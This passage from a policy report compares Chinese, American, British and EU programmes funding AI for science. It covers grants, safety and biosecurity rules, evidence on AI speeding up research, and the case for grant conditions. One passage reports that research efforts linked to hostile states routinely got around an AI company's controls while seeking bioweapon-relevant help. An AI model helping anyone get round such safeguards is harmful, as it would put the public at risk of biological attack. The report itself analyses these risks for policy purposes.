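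The Chinese Academy of Sciences and state-backed laboratories also build tools for other scientists. The academy's scientific foundation model, Panshi, connects to 90 petabytes of data, 170 million papers and more than 300 computing tools, according to 科技导报's *AI+科学技术让发现提速、转化提效、方法可证* (2025). The Shanghai AI Laboratory has a platform with more than 200 AI agents for different sciences. The journal presents both systems as examples of "AI Plus", but the institutions had begun this work before the State Council published its opinions.

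#### A national grant for heat-proof proteins

NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025) invited proposals for a national programme on "explainable and generalizable" AI, meaning AI whose workings people can understand and which copes with unfamiliar problems. NSFC wants the programme to advance AI and its use in science, and to support China's "dominant" position in technological competition. It planned to make about 15 grants of 400,000 yuan, six of 3 million yuan, and three of 8 to 12 million yuan. These would total 48 to 60 million yuan in direct costs, or roughly $7 million to $8 million.

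One of the topics for a 3 million yuan grant (about $420,000 over four years) is the design of biological parts that survive extreme conditions. The winning team would:

1. collect data on microbes that live in extreme environments
2. train a model on the sequences, structures and functions of their proteins and genetic material
3. use it to predict which molecules can tolerate great heat, pressure or acidity
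4. design new ones and test them in a laboratory
5. adapt the ones that work for industry or medicine

This is close to the invented enzyme laboratory, except that people would probably do most of the experiments. NSFC requires the team to follow the programme's data-sharing rules and attend its conferences. The guide does not require anyone to check the model's designs for toxins, although applicants must also follow NSFC's general rules for the year.

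The same programme pays for research into why deep learning works and why it fails on unfamiliar data. NSFC funds this research to improve AI, but it overlaps with the interpretability and robustness work that the White House recommended in its AI Action Plan, so some of the money is in effect spent on safety.

#### Beijing's plan for autonomous laboratories

Beijing has gone further than most cities. Its draft plan for AI in science for 2025 to 2027, 北京市科委's *北京市加快人工智能赋能的科学研究高质量发展行动计划（2025-2027年）*, set modest numerical targets of serving at least 100 organisations, applying AI in at least four fields and producing more than eight showcase examples. A second plan, for 2026 to 2028, came out in the summer of 2026. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Interpretation of Implementation Plan of Beijing for Accelerating AI-Empowered Scientific Research (2026–2028)* (2026) describes 18 tasks and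 six fields, from high-energy physics to breeding, but gives no numerical targets or total budget.

The plan centres on autonomous laboratories, and Beijing already has some of what they need. 京报网's *北京将打造全球科学智能创新中枢！最新实施方案* (2026) describes a research platform with more than 4.5 million users across the country, who can control more than 1,800 instruments with instructions in ordinary language. Beijing also has 17 of China's 20 national scientific data centres and 145 state key laboratories. Because it has a better starting point than almost any other Chinese city, its results may be a poor guide to what Chongqing can achieve.

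*北京力争到2028年建成全球科学智能创新中枢* (鲍, 2026) reports that the city will support the builders of these laboratories with innovation vouchers and special bonds. Vouchers usually help small companies pay for a laboratory's services, so the laboratory gets the money only if it attracts customers. Chinese local governments are supposed to repay special bonds from the income of the projects they fund. Both methods favour laboratories that can earn income, such as by testing battery materials for companies, over those that do basic research, such as on dark matter.

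The city's science foundation also makes ordinary grants. In one 2026 round, it offered 300,000 yuan for small joint projects and 1 million or 3 million yuan for large ones (北京市自然科学基金委员会办公室, 2026). AI is only one of many eligible fields.

The city of Beijing has also promised standards and a grading system for autonomous laboratories. Funding only laboratories that met a standard on dangerous designs would be a strong safety condition, but the published summaries do not make clear whether the standards will cover safety or only performance.

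### Why nobody knows the total

China does not publish a figure for public spending on AI for science. The published sums cover either far more than this spending or only a small part of it.

| Sum | What it covers | How much is AI for science? |
|---|---|---|
| 3.92 trillion yuan (2025) | All research and development in China, public and private | Unpublished |
| 426.4 billion yuan (2026) | The central government's own science budget, up 10% | Unpublished |
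| 48 to 60 million yuan (2025) | NSFC's call on explainable AI | Perhaps a third |
| No public figure | The national major project on AI | Unpublished |
| No public figure | Beijing's plan for 2026 to 2028 | All of it |

The first figure is from Xinhua's *China outlines sci-tech priorities for 2026-2030 to underpin high-quality development* (2026) and the second is from 刘's *加紧培育壮大新动能 中央本级科技支出预算增长10%* (2026), which also reports that central spending on basic research rose by 16.3% in 2026. Chinese scientists therefore have less reason than American ones to fear that AI is taking money from other research.

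Outsiders who want a total have to build it from individual calls. The "perhaps a third" in the table is a rough estimate made this way. NSFC listed five topics for small grants, nine for medium grants and three for large grants. One small topic, four medium ones and one large one are clearly about a science such as chemistry or materials, and the rest are about AI itself. If NSFC divided the money for each grant size evenly among its topics, science would get 17 to 21 million yuan, or about 35%. But reviewers choose the best proposals and need not divide the money evenly, and the large grants alone could change the share considerably.

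Estimating spending for the whole country means repeating this for every funder, then guessing at the spending of cities and state laboratories that publish little. Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tried something similar for all AI research in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (2019). They estimated that the government probably spent a few billion dollars in 2018, with a high estimate about four times the low one. Any dollar figure for China's AI-for-science programmes deserves at least as much caution.

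### What scarce chips mean for science

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, although it has changed the rules several times. According to the European Commission, China has about a fifth as much AI computing capacity as the United States. In response, the State Council aims to develop Chinese chips, connect scattered data centres so they can share work, and build more in the west, where land and electricity are cheaper.

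The shortage matters less for many scientific models than for frontier AI. One of NSFC's large grants requires the team to train a new kind of language model with at least 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on at least 1 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb gives the computing needed:

6 × 7 billion parameters × 1 trillion tokens = 4.2 × 10²² calculations

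This is about 240 times less than the EU's 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk. It would take about 15 days on 256 Nvidia A100 chips, released in 2020, running at 40% of their top speed. A good Chinese university or state laboratory can get that much computing power, and many models of proteins or materials need less.

AI scientists are a harder case because they work best on a strong general model, and running one all day for thousands of researchers takes many chips. The priorities for 2026 to 2030 therefore depend more on chips than the 2023 programme did. Scientists around the world have also written much of their code for Nvidia's chips, and would have to adapt and retest it to use Chinese ones. 京报网 quotes Zhang Jianzhong, founder of the Chinese chipmaker Moore Threads, welcoming Beijing's plan as an opportunity for domestic computing. He would gain from the plan, but his view is reasonable,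 because a city that pays for laboratories can also give Chinese chips their first scientific users.

### The safety rules

The "AI Plus" opinions have two paragraphs on law and safety. The State Council calls for better laws and ethical codes, stronger risk monitoring, and protection against opaque models, false output and bias. It also wants an "inclusive and prudent" approach that treats different risks differently. The translators point out that the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official can read many of these sentences as referring to accidents, attackers or both. Neither paragraph makes research funding depend on a safety test. Scientists' duties are in four other sets of rules.

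| Rules | Binding? | Do they cover research models? | Does funding depend on them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures for generative AI services (2023) | Yes | No, unless the public can use the model | No |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, revised 2025) | No | Yes, as advice | The public calls do not mention it |
| Measures for science and technology ethics review (2023) | Yes | Yes, if the research raises ethical risks | Yes, in the national major project's latest round |
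| Biosecurity Law (2021) | Yes | They cover laboratory work more clearly than design software | No; it applies whoever pays |

#### Registration and content rules

China's internet regulator and six other agencies issued the measures for generative AI in July 2023. They apply to services that produce text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the government. It must also keep the service from producing banned content, such as calls to overthrow the state.

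Article 2 exempts research institutions and companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A university can therefore train a protein model for its own laboratory without registering it. If the university later offered a science chatbot to the public, the rules could apply. The tests mainly cover political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and people's rights, and were not designed to check whether a chatbot could help someone design a toxin.

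#### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The framework deals more directly with the dangers of advanced AI. A national committee on cybersecurity standards published it in September 2024 and revised it a year later. It warns that AI could make it easier to obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the revised version gives more attention to people losing control of AI and to the risks of open-source models. Its recommendations are relevant to research because they cover every stage of a model's life, including development. But they are only guidance, so a laboratory that ignores them doesn't break the law or lose its grants. Officials could turn parts of the framework into binding standards later.

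#### Ethics review

The ethics measures took effect in December 2023 and cover research on people and animals, as well as other work that could endanger health, the environment or public order. Institutions that do sensitive research in AI, medicine or the life sciences must set up an ethics committee. For seven kinds of work, outside experts must review the committee's decision. These include creating new species that could have a large effect on people or nature, and developing highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that endanger safety or health. An AI that chose biological experiments for a robot to carry out might count as such a system, although the measures do not mention autonomous laboratories.

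The November 2026 call for the national major project requires every proposal that raises ethical issues to go through ethics review and include the documents. The June notice for the previous round, 科学网's *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项第一批公开项目申报指南发布* (2026), did not mention this requirement. Applicants already had to follow the ethics measures then, but the funder now asks for proof. This is a real safety condition because a team without the required documents should fail the first check.

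It has two weaknesses. First, the applicants and their institution initially decide whether a project raises ethical issues, and the institution, which wants the grant, also appoints the committee. Second, like the EU's ethics review, it looks at a proposal and can miss experiments that an AI agent suggests afterwards. The office's later assessments could catch these experiments, but the notice describes the assessments as a way of judging progress.

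#### Biosecurity law

The Biosecurity Law has applied to both private and public laboratories since April 2021. It divides biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk. Only organisations established in China may do high-risk or medium-risk work, and they must first get approval or notify the authorities. Buyers of equipment and biological materials on a control list must register the items so that officials can trace them, and individuals may not own them.

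If the hypothetical enzyme laboratory were in Beijing, this law would cover its robots and samples, and its ethics committee would probably have to approve the project. It is less clear whether the law would cover the model. A team that only designed sequences on a computer might not count as doing risky biotechnology until someone tried to make one of them. The law does not itself require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers' orders.

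### Real constraint or paperwork?

Analysts disagree about how much these rules restrain anyone. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) that foreigners are wrong to dismiss them. Companies must give the government information about their algorithms, and officials learn from each set of rules how to write and enforce the next. Several hundred generative AI services had registered by 2025, so the rules are being applied. Scientists can also face severe punishment. In 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison after he edited the genes of human embryos that became babies.

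The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang takes the opposite view in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). She argues that the AI rules do little to protect the Chinese public and mainly signal the government's support for the industry's growth. She warns that this leniency could lead to accidents. NSFC's own 2024 complaint about inadequate safety frameworks gives her argument some support.

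China enforces its content rules because the Communist Party cares a great deal about what people read, but those rules barely affect models used for science. The ethics measures and the Biosecurity Law matter more for AI-aided research, and there is much less public evidence about how officials enforce them. The case of He Jiankui, who created gene-edited babies, shows that the state will punish a scandal after the fact. The checks of the time failed to stop him, and the government wrote both the measures and the law afterwards. It is not yet clear whether an ethics committee has ever stopped a publicly funded AI project, because China does not routinely publish such decisions.

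## Evidence that AI speeds up science

The American, British, European and Chinese programmes all assume that AI makes discovery faster. Only the United States has set a numerical goal for science as a whole, which is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. Testing the assumption first requires deciding what would count as reaching that goal, which is difficult.

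### What doubling would mean

Doubling productivity in ten years requires growth of about 7.2% a year (1.072¹⁰ ≈ 2). Productivity is output divided by input, and the Energy Department has not settled which outputs and inputs to count. When the department launched the Genesis Mission, it applied the goal to "American science and engineering". By June 2026, Gil was applying it to "America's trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine", according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). Companies do most of that research with their own money, and the department has little control over it.

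Scientific productivity can be measured by several outputs. Papers are easy to count, but AI can help scientists write more of them without helping them discover more. Patent counts are also unreliable, because a company can split one invention into several patents. The cost of a result, such as one protein structure, is closer to what most people mean by productivity, but it can only be compared across similar results. The public cares most about treatments and materials in use, but these arrive too late to measure progress towards a ten-year goal. Most new drugs that reach patients by 2035 will come from research that began before the mission did.

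The number of papers per NSF dollar can also rise because funding falls. If Congress cut NSF's budget by 55%, as the administration has asked, papers from earlier grants would keep appearing for some years, so the ratio could more than double even though science had lost money.

None of the four governments appears to have published a baseline and a method for measuring progress from it. FedScoop reported after a House hearing in December 2025 that the Energy Department was still choosing its measures of success. Two months later the department made research productivity one of five topics at a meeting of more than 400 university and charity leaders, according to its *Summaries of Participant Breakout Sessions* (2026). The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Science A New Golden Age* (2026) proposes a different test: whether researchers in ten years feel free to pursue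 vital questions that they cannot pursue now. Surveying researchers could test this, but it would not show whether productivity had doubled. Britain's 100-day drug target, the EU's spending aims and China's targets for the use of AI agents do not measure the productivity of science either.

### What AlphaFold changed

How much AlphaFold appears to have sped up science depends heavily on the measure used. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) treats its release as a natural experiment, meaning an event that happens to divide a population much as a researcher would in a trial. The data cover about 570,000 relatively important proteins, of which only 8% had a measured structure before AlphaFold. Biologists learned little from its predictions for that 8%, but most of the other proteins had a structure they could see for the first time. If the predictions speed up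 research, work on the proteins with newly available structures should have grown faster than work on the 8%.

| Measure | Change after the predictions came out in July 2021 |
|---|---|
| Proteins with a measured or predicted structure | More than a thousandfold increase |
| New structures measured by experiment | Almost no change |
| Papers on proteins that had no structure before | Up 16% to 25% relative to proteins that had one, and more than 35% by 2024 |
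| Early drug tests on those proteins | No clear change by 2024 |

An official could therefore use AlphaFold to report that productivity had risen a thousandfold, by about a fifth or not at all.

Biologists still measure as many protein structures as before, partly because AlphaFold's predictions help them do it. They have to turn the data from an X-ray experiment into a three-dimensional model, which is easier when they have a rough model to start from. By the end of 2024, they had used an AlphaFold prediction this way for more than half of the new structures with no close relative among measured proteins, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026).

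This is some of the best evidence that an AI tool changed science, because biologists did not have AlphaFold in mind when they chose which protein structures to solve before 2021. But the increase in papers is relative to other proteins, so some of it may come from researchers moving away from those proteins. The result for drugs is also uncertain, because drug companies often keep their early tests secret and three years is a short time to learn what a protein does and whether it matters in a disease.

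### Do scientists who use AI produce more?

Most large studies count papers. The largest is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which Nature published in 2026. The researchers trained a language model to tell from a paper's title and abstract whether the research used AI. Of 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025, the model identified about 311,000, or 0.75%, as using AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, received almost five times as many citations and began leading projects 1.37 years sooner.

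The threefold difference in output can't all be attributed to AI, because scientists who publish more have more chances to be counted as AI users. If every paper had the same 0.75% chance of using AI, a scientist with 40 papers would have a 26% chance of having at least one AI paper, compared with 3% for a scientist with four. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Most of their data also predate chatbots.

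The researchers found that AI papers covered a narrower range of subjects than other papers, a drawback for science as a whole. They represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space, with papers on similar subjects close together, and found that a sample of AI papers covered 4.63% less of the space than a sample of other papers. AI research clustered in subjects with plenty of data. Scientists who built on the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less, which suggests that many teams were working on the same popular problem without using each other's results.

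AlphaFold seems to have broadened science, probably because it supplied data where there had been none. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) also studied its release in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, and argue that AI can redirect scientists' attention instead of narrowing it. Programmes that pay for data in neglected fields are therefore likely to broaden science more than programmes that only pay for models.

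#### How much chatbots add

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked specifically at the models behind chatbots. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and used software to look for signs of AI writing in the abstracts. They assumed that a scientist started using AI in the month when their first abstract with such signs appeared. After that month, scientists' output was 36% higher on a server used mainly for physics, mathematics and computing, 53% higher on one for biology and 60% higher on one for social science.

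Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found a flaw in this way of dating adoption. By definition, the software flagged nothing in the month before a scientist's first flagged paper. It is more likely to flag nothing when a scientist posts few papers, so that month tends to be a slow one. Output then appears to rise afterwards even if AI has no effect. In a simple model, the false rise is:

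p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the share of papers that the software flags

If the AI detector flags 14.7% of papers, output will seem to rise by 17% even if it hasn't risen. Renault and colleagues also replaced the detector with a search for the ordinary words "data", "paper" and "find". They measured a rise of about 45%, slightly more than the 43% they got with a copy of the real detector.

In their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accepted that the flaw was real and tried methods that it could not affect. A cautious comparison that included scientists who started using AI later gave a gain of about 7%. Comparing the same scientists' output in early 2022 and early 2024 gave a gain of 17% to 25%, but this would include the effects of anything else that changed in those two years. The researchers do not claim that AI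 caused either increase.

The gain in papers is probably real but much smaller than the first figures suggested. The American goal requires growth of about 7% every year for ten years, so a single gain of 7% covers only about one of those years. The papers may also be worse. In the 2025 study, papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published in a journal or conference if people had written the abstract themselves, but less likely if AI had helped. Editors can therefore no longer use complex writing as a rough guide to quality, and they now have more papers to read.

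Bekkerman, Li and colleagues examined the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026). About 1,000 of the 14,500 common words they tested became noticeably more or less frequent after 2022, but most trends in the papers' structure, range of topics and number of authors continued. They saw no sign that chatbots were narrowing science. Topics in computer science had been converging since well before 2022, and most of the apparent narrowing in biology and medicine came from standard wording about matters such as licences.

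The paper's title claims more than its evidence supports. The researchers measured how scientists write and who they write with, and a great discovery could leave both unchanged. They also found that the number of papers in computer science and physics grew faster after 2022, which is consistent with a modest gain in output.

### The materials study that MIT disowned

Until May 2025, there seemed to be much better evidence. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described a large American company that had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in random order. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, which led to 39% more patent filings and 17% more product innovation.

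The author was then a doctoral student at MIT. MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists acknowledged in the paper, said that nobody should rely on the paper's findings.

The paper had seemed to fill two gaps in the studies of preprints. Because the company had supposedly chosen at random who got the tool first, the results would have shown that AI caused the gain, not just that better scientists chose to use it. The paper also followed the gain from new materials to patents and then to products, which is the part of the acceleration rationale that matters most to the public. AI may well help companies find materials, but the 44% figure is not evidence that it does. No comparable study seems to have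 replaced the paper. Later in 2025, the Innovation Growth Lab (2025), which studies innovation policy, still found little robust evidence of AI's effects on science as a whole.

### Mathematics and the slow steps elsewhere

The 2026 results in mathematics are far more dramatic than those in the studies of papers. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, which adds up to about a century of agent time. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which the company denies having seen.

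In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) includes a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean version was ready one day after the models found the proof.

These results are strong evidence that frontier AI can speed up discovery. Amodei predicted that many copies of a model could work on science at once, and this is now happening in mathematics. Mathematics suits them because most of the work is thinking and a computer can check the answer. But checking can still delay progress. OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts in October and withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported. Fewer than half came with proofs that a computer could check, so mathematicians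 have to read the others.

In most sciences the slow steps are physical. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, and AI makes the design stage ten times faster:

| Stage | Before | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing a molecule | 2 years | 0.2 years |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 2 years | 2 years |
| Trials in people and approval | 6 years | 6 years |
| Total | 10 years | 8.2 years |

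Although design is ten times faster, the drug arrives only 1.22 times as fast. If design took no time at all, the drug would still take eight years. The general rule is:

total speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

Here, s is the share of the time that AI can speed up, and k is how many times faster it makes that share. In the example, s is 0.2 and k is 10. However large k becomes, the overall speed cannot double unless s is at least half. To double it, AI would therefore have to speed up some of the tests or trials as well. Hill and Stein cite a similar argument by the economist Benjamin Jones to explain why drug research has not yet followed AlphaFold's predictions.

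The calculation leaves out the possibility that AI could make drug trials more likely to succeed. If better-designed molecules raised the success rate from one in ten to one in five, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, even if each took just as long. AI might also find early signs in patients that predict a drug's long-term effects, though regulators would need years of data before they trusted those signs.

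Developing new materials also involves slow steps. A company with a promising battery material still has to make it by the tonne, keep the quality constant and show that the battery lasts for years. AI can help the company choose which materials are worth this effort, but it will save less time on building the factory.

### A measured gain in hurricane forecasting

The US National Hurricane Center, a public agency, has used AI models since June 2025. Google DeepMind's model now makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The extra day gives mayors much more time to decide whether to evacuate a town.

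Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist, compared the model with the centre's official forecasts in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026). From the start of the 2026 season to 6 September, the model was up to 30% better at predicting a storm's path five days ahead and about as good at predicting its strength. The comparison covers only part of one season, and a run of unusual storms could change the figures.

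Even so, the Genesis Mission lacks this kind of measurement. The agency records where it expects a storm to go, the storm arrives within days, and anyone can calculate the error in miles. The agency had also scored its older methods, so it had a baseline before the AI model was introduced. A better forecast is not a scientific discovery, though, and it saves lives only if people act on it. But the example shows that a government can benefit from a company's AI without paying to make frontier AI more capable. The centre needed good records, a fair test and forecasters willing to change their methods.

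### How much credit the programmes deserve

Very little of this evidence concerns the four governments' current programmes. The AlphaFold data end in 2024 and the preprint data in June 2024, before any of the programmes began. The Department of Energy announced its first teams for the Genesis challenges only in July 2026, so it is too early to credit the mission with much.

Earlier public spending deserves much more credit. IFP points out that the Energy Department's Brookhaven National Laboratory started the collection that became the Protein Data Bank. Hill and Stein estimate that measuring one structure costs around $100,000 or more. At that price, the roughly 130,000 different structures that biologists have measured would have cost about $13 billion.

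Specialised tools have the best measured record in sciences that depend on observation or experiment. AlphaFold drew biologists to neglected proteins, and DeepMind's weather model beat the official forecasts. For frontier AI, the evidence in those sciences is mostly that scientists write somewhat more papers. That evidence comes from models that are now years out of date, and today's much more capable models may already be doing more than these studies could detect. Agrawal and colleagues expect the benefits to vary by stage of research as well as by field, with larger gains in design than in choosing questions.

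Mathematics is the exception, because frontier AI has clearly sped up discovery there. This supports the claim that more capable general models will speed up at least some of science. It is weaker support for the claim that governments should help build such models, since companies produced the mathematical results with their own models and nothing suggests they needed a public programme.

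## Safety conditions compared, and the case for and against them

The four governments differ a good deal on what scientists should have to do in return for public support of AI in science. Faster discovery may justify that support, but it does not determine which conditions should come with it.

| Programme | Safety conditions | Security rules | Parallel safety spending | General law | Who enforces the conditions | If a recipient breaks them |
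|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan | Life sciences grant holders must buy DNA from screened suppliers; a related policy bans funding for dangerous pathogen experiments | Secure computers for restricted data | Proposed research on interpretability and control; CAISI's voluntary tests | State AI laws, but no broad federal one | Funding agencies, while NIST tests the screening services | Loss of funding and up to five years' exclusion |
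| US Genesis Mission | None of its own; the biology rules above cover some projects | User vetting, cybersecurity, export controls | A safety team in the models consortium; biosecurity computing at Livermore | As above | Funding agencies, for the biology rules | As above for biology; the Genesis order sets no penalty |
| UK AI for Science Strategy | None yet; ministers have promised a "framework for safe deployment" | Unclear | AI Security Institute; AI Biosecurity Lab | No frontier AI law | No named body | Nothing specified |
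| EU's RAISE | Ethics review and a misuse check | No organisations established in China | A planned hub to evaluate scientific models | AI Act, which exempts models built only for research | European Commission | The Commission can reject or end the grant |
| China's "AI Plus" | Ethics review documents, for the national major project on AI | Only mainland institutions and approved ones in Hong Kong and Macao | Some research on explainable AI | Ethics measures and the Biosecurity Law | The project office and institutions' own ethics committees | The application should fail its first check |

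Nearly all the real conditions concern biology, and governments wrote most of them for laboratories, not AI. None of the programmes requires anyone to test a scientific model for dangerous abilities before researchers use it.

The checks also happen at different times. European and Chinese reviewers mainly look at a proposal before the work begins, when nobody knows what an AI agent will suggest six months later. American rules suit that problem better because they also cover work in progress. Suppliers will have to screen DNA orders throughout a project, and the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) directs lead scientists to keep reassessing their work after they receive the grant. The policy also bans federal funding for experiments that would make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist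 a drug, if the result could seriously harm society.

Suppose the AI in the invented enzyme laboratory proposes a more stable version of a toxin halfway through a federally funded project. If the experiment might fall under the ban, the lead scientist must stop it at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. For proposals with a smaller chance of such a result, a government review body must advise the agency before the agency funds them, within 90 days if practicable. The system relies on scientists to recognise the danger, though the review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which they report none.

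### Arguments for conditions

Governments have leverage over university biologists, who can rarely do without public money. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) argued that a rule covering whole institutions, and all federal research money for synthetic DNA, would "rapidly drive market adoption" of screening. A supplier that wanted university customers would have to screen. Private funders can set terms too. The Bio Funders Compact, which NTI helped create, helps them spot proposals that need extra review.

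Governments have less leverage over companies that give more than they receive. The Energy Department relies on such companies for tools and computing credits for the Genesis Mission, so it is in a weak position to demand safety tests from them. It could still ask for tests in exchange for things the companies want, including scientific data and the chance to win over researchers. Conditions that depend on one administration are also fragile. ARI warned that "policy whiplash" could remove suppliers' incentive to invest in screening.

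A second reason for conditions is that AI may lead to more laboratory accidents. In GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026, Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman point out that accidents have long happened in legitimate research and secret weapons programmes. They expect AI to increase the number of experiments and of people attempting them, including hobbyists and staff at poorly funded laboratories with little safety expertise. Most accidents do limited harm, but a few could do much more.

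This is a forecast, and there is little data to test it. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reports that gaps in the data make it hard even to set a baseline for how much AI adds to biological capability. Automation could make each experiment safer, since a contaminated needle cannot infect a robot. But if AI lets a laboratory run ten times as many experiments, the accident rate per experiment has to fall by 90% to keep the total number of accidents the same.

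The evidence on misuse is more concrete. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that between December and August, Anthropic disrupted five attempts to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses. Anthropic saw the cases as evidence that research efforts linked to hostile states routinely get around its controls, but it did not conclude that an attack was imminent. In a separate survey of more than 100 national security experts, which reflects informed opinion rather than measured risk, 70% thought AI already made it meaningfully more likely that someone would develop a bioweapon, or would make it so within two to three years.

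Making a pathogen still takes equipment, materials and skill. Harvard's Belfer Center judges that these physical obstacles still matter but are weakening. DNA screening is one of them, and it can improve. According to Jake Jordan of NTI, a joint effort to patch the screening software raised detection of harmful proteins redesigned by AI to 72% on average, and to 97% for the versions most likely to still work.

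A hostile state's weapons programme will not apply for an American or European grant. Conditions on public money therefore guard better against carelessness than against deliberate misuse, except where they change what suppliers do for all their customers.

To counter malicious use, governments may do better to pay for defences first. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue for "deterrence by resilience", meaning that an attacker has less to gain if a country can detect an outbreak early, trace its source and recover quickly. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, wants several layers of defence in place before anyone shows that an AI-enabled weapon works. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues similarly for building ways to check biological AI in advance. Governments were unprepared when Anthropic's Claude Mythos turned out to be good at finding and exploiting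 software flaws, and SecureBio wants to avoid a similar surprise in biology.

Work on defences also carries risks. Vaccine researchers may need some of the same knowledge as an attacker, such as which mutations let a virus escape immunity. Laboratories that work on defence may therefore need the strictest safety rules.

### Arguments against conditions

Delaying research can cost lives. In 2025 the US government paused 40 projects that might have counted as dangerous gain-of-function research. About half concerned tuberculosis, which kills more than a million people a year but spreads slowly and is treatable. According to 科技导报, the projects were to stay paused after the July 2026 policy came out, while agencies worked out the details. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter rules, said the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi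 Gronvall said it was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

Both complaints are about vague wording more than review itself. A check with a clear test and a firm deadline would avoid much of this harm. Supporters of safety rules accept that badly designed rules can do harm. Jordan, who calls for "guardrails, not brakes", concedes that if guardrails are badly designed, "innovations arrive late or stall entirely".

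Governments also argue that if one country stops to test its models, a rival may win the patents or the military advantage. This worry is more reasonable for frontier AI, where a few months may matter, than for laboratory safety. The EU and China already attach ethics checks to some of their grants, so an American check would not be unusual.

Specialists in rival countries also agree on more than their governments do. Organisations in the United States, Britain, China and Russia have endorsed INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025). The endorsers include the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In the summer of 2026 NTI and Concordia AI, which works in China and Singapore, launched a group to standardise tests of what AI models can do in biology. None of this binds a government. But a country has reason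 to check its own laboratories even if no rival does the same, because a pathogen that escaped from an American laboratory, for example, would probably infect Americans first.

Small institutions' complaint about paperwork is more convincing. Under the July policy, an institution must set up a review panel of at least five experts with no conflicts of interest, name a contact person, train its researchers every year and certify its funding applications. A large university can give this work to its existing safety office, but a small college may struggle to find five qualified people who are not involved in the project. CITI Program points out that the policy is inconsistent about who needs a panel, since one passage covers only institutions whose research could prove dangerous and another covers every institution with federal life sciences money.

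Funders can reduce this burden by matching the paperwork to the risk. NIH (2026), the main American funder of medical research, has drafted a biosafety policy that would let one or a few members of a safety committee approve certain low-risk experiments on the committee's behalf, which current rules forbid. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes the aim as covering all biohazards while "removing red tape for low-risk research". Small colleges could also share a committee, if agencies allowed it.

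The last objection is that general law would work better than funding conditions, because it also binds people who take no public money. CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk* found that the American government often cannot tell what privately funded research involves. For DNA screening, this objection is probably right. AEI adds that under a universal rule, suppliers that refused to comply would lose access to the world's largest market for synthetic DNA.

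But general law does not always cover more than grant terms do. The EU's AI Act exempts models built only for research, while the Commission's ethics review can cover the same work. Laws also take time to pass, and neither Congress nor the British government has yet closed the gaps that their own experts have identified. Grant conditions can protect people in the meantime and show legislators which checks are practical. Sokhansanj and Arnold see the Genesis Mission as a chance for the government to learn how to oversee AI-aided science while funding it.

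### What a six-month delay would cost

A simple model can show which facts matter most in the argument over delay. Its figures are all illustrative. It assumes that the Genesis Mission meets its goal of doubling scientific productivity within a decade, and that growth is smooth. It also assumes that spending stays level, so research output doubles too.

Call this year's output 1. After t years, yearly output is 2^(t/10), and the total for the decade is:

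(10 ÷ ln 2) × (2 − 1) ≈ 14.43 years of present output

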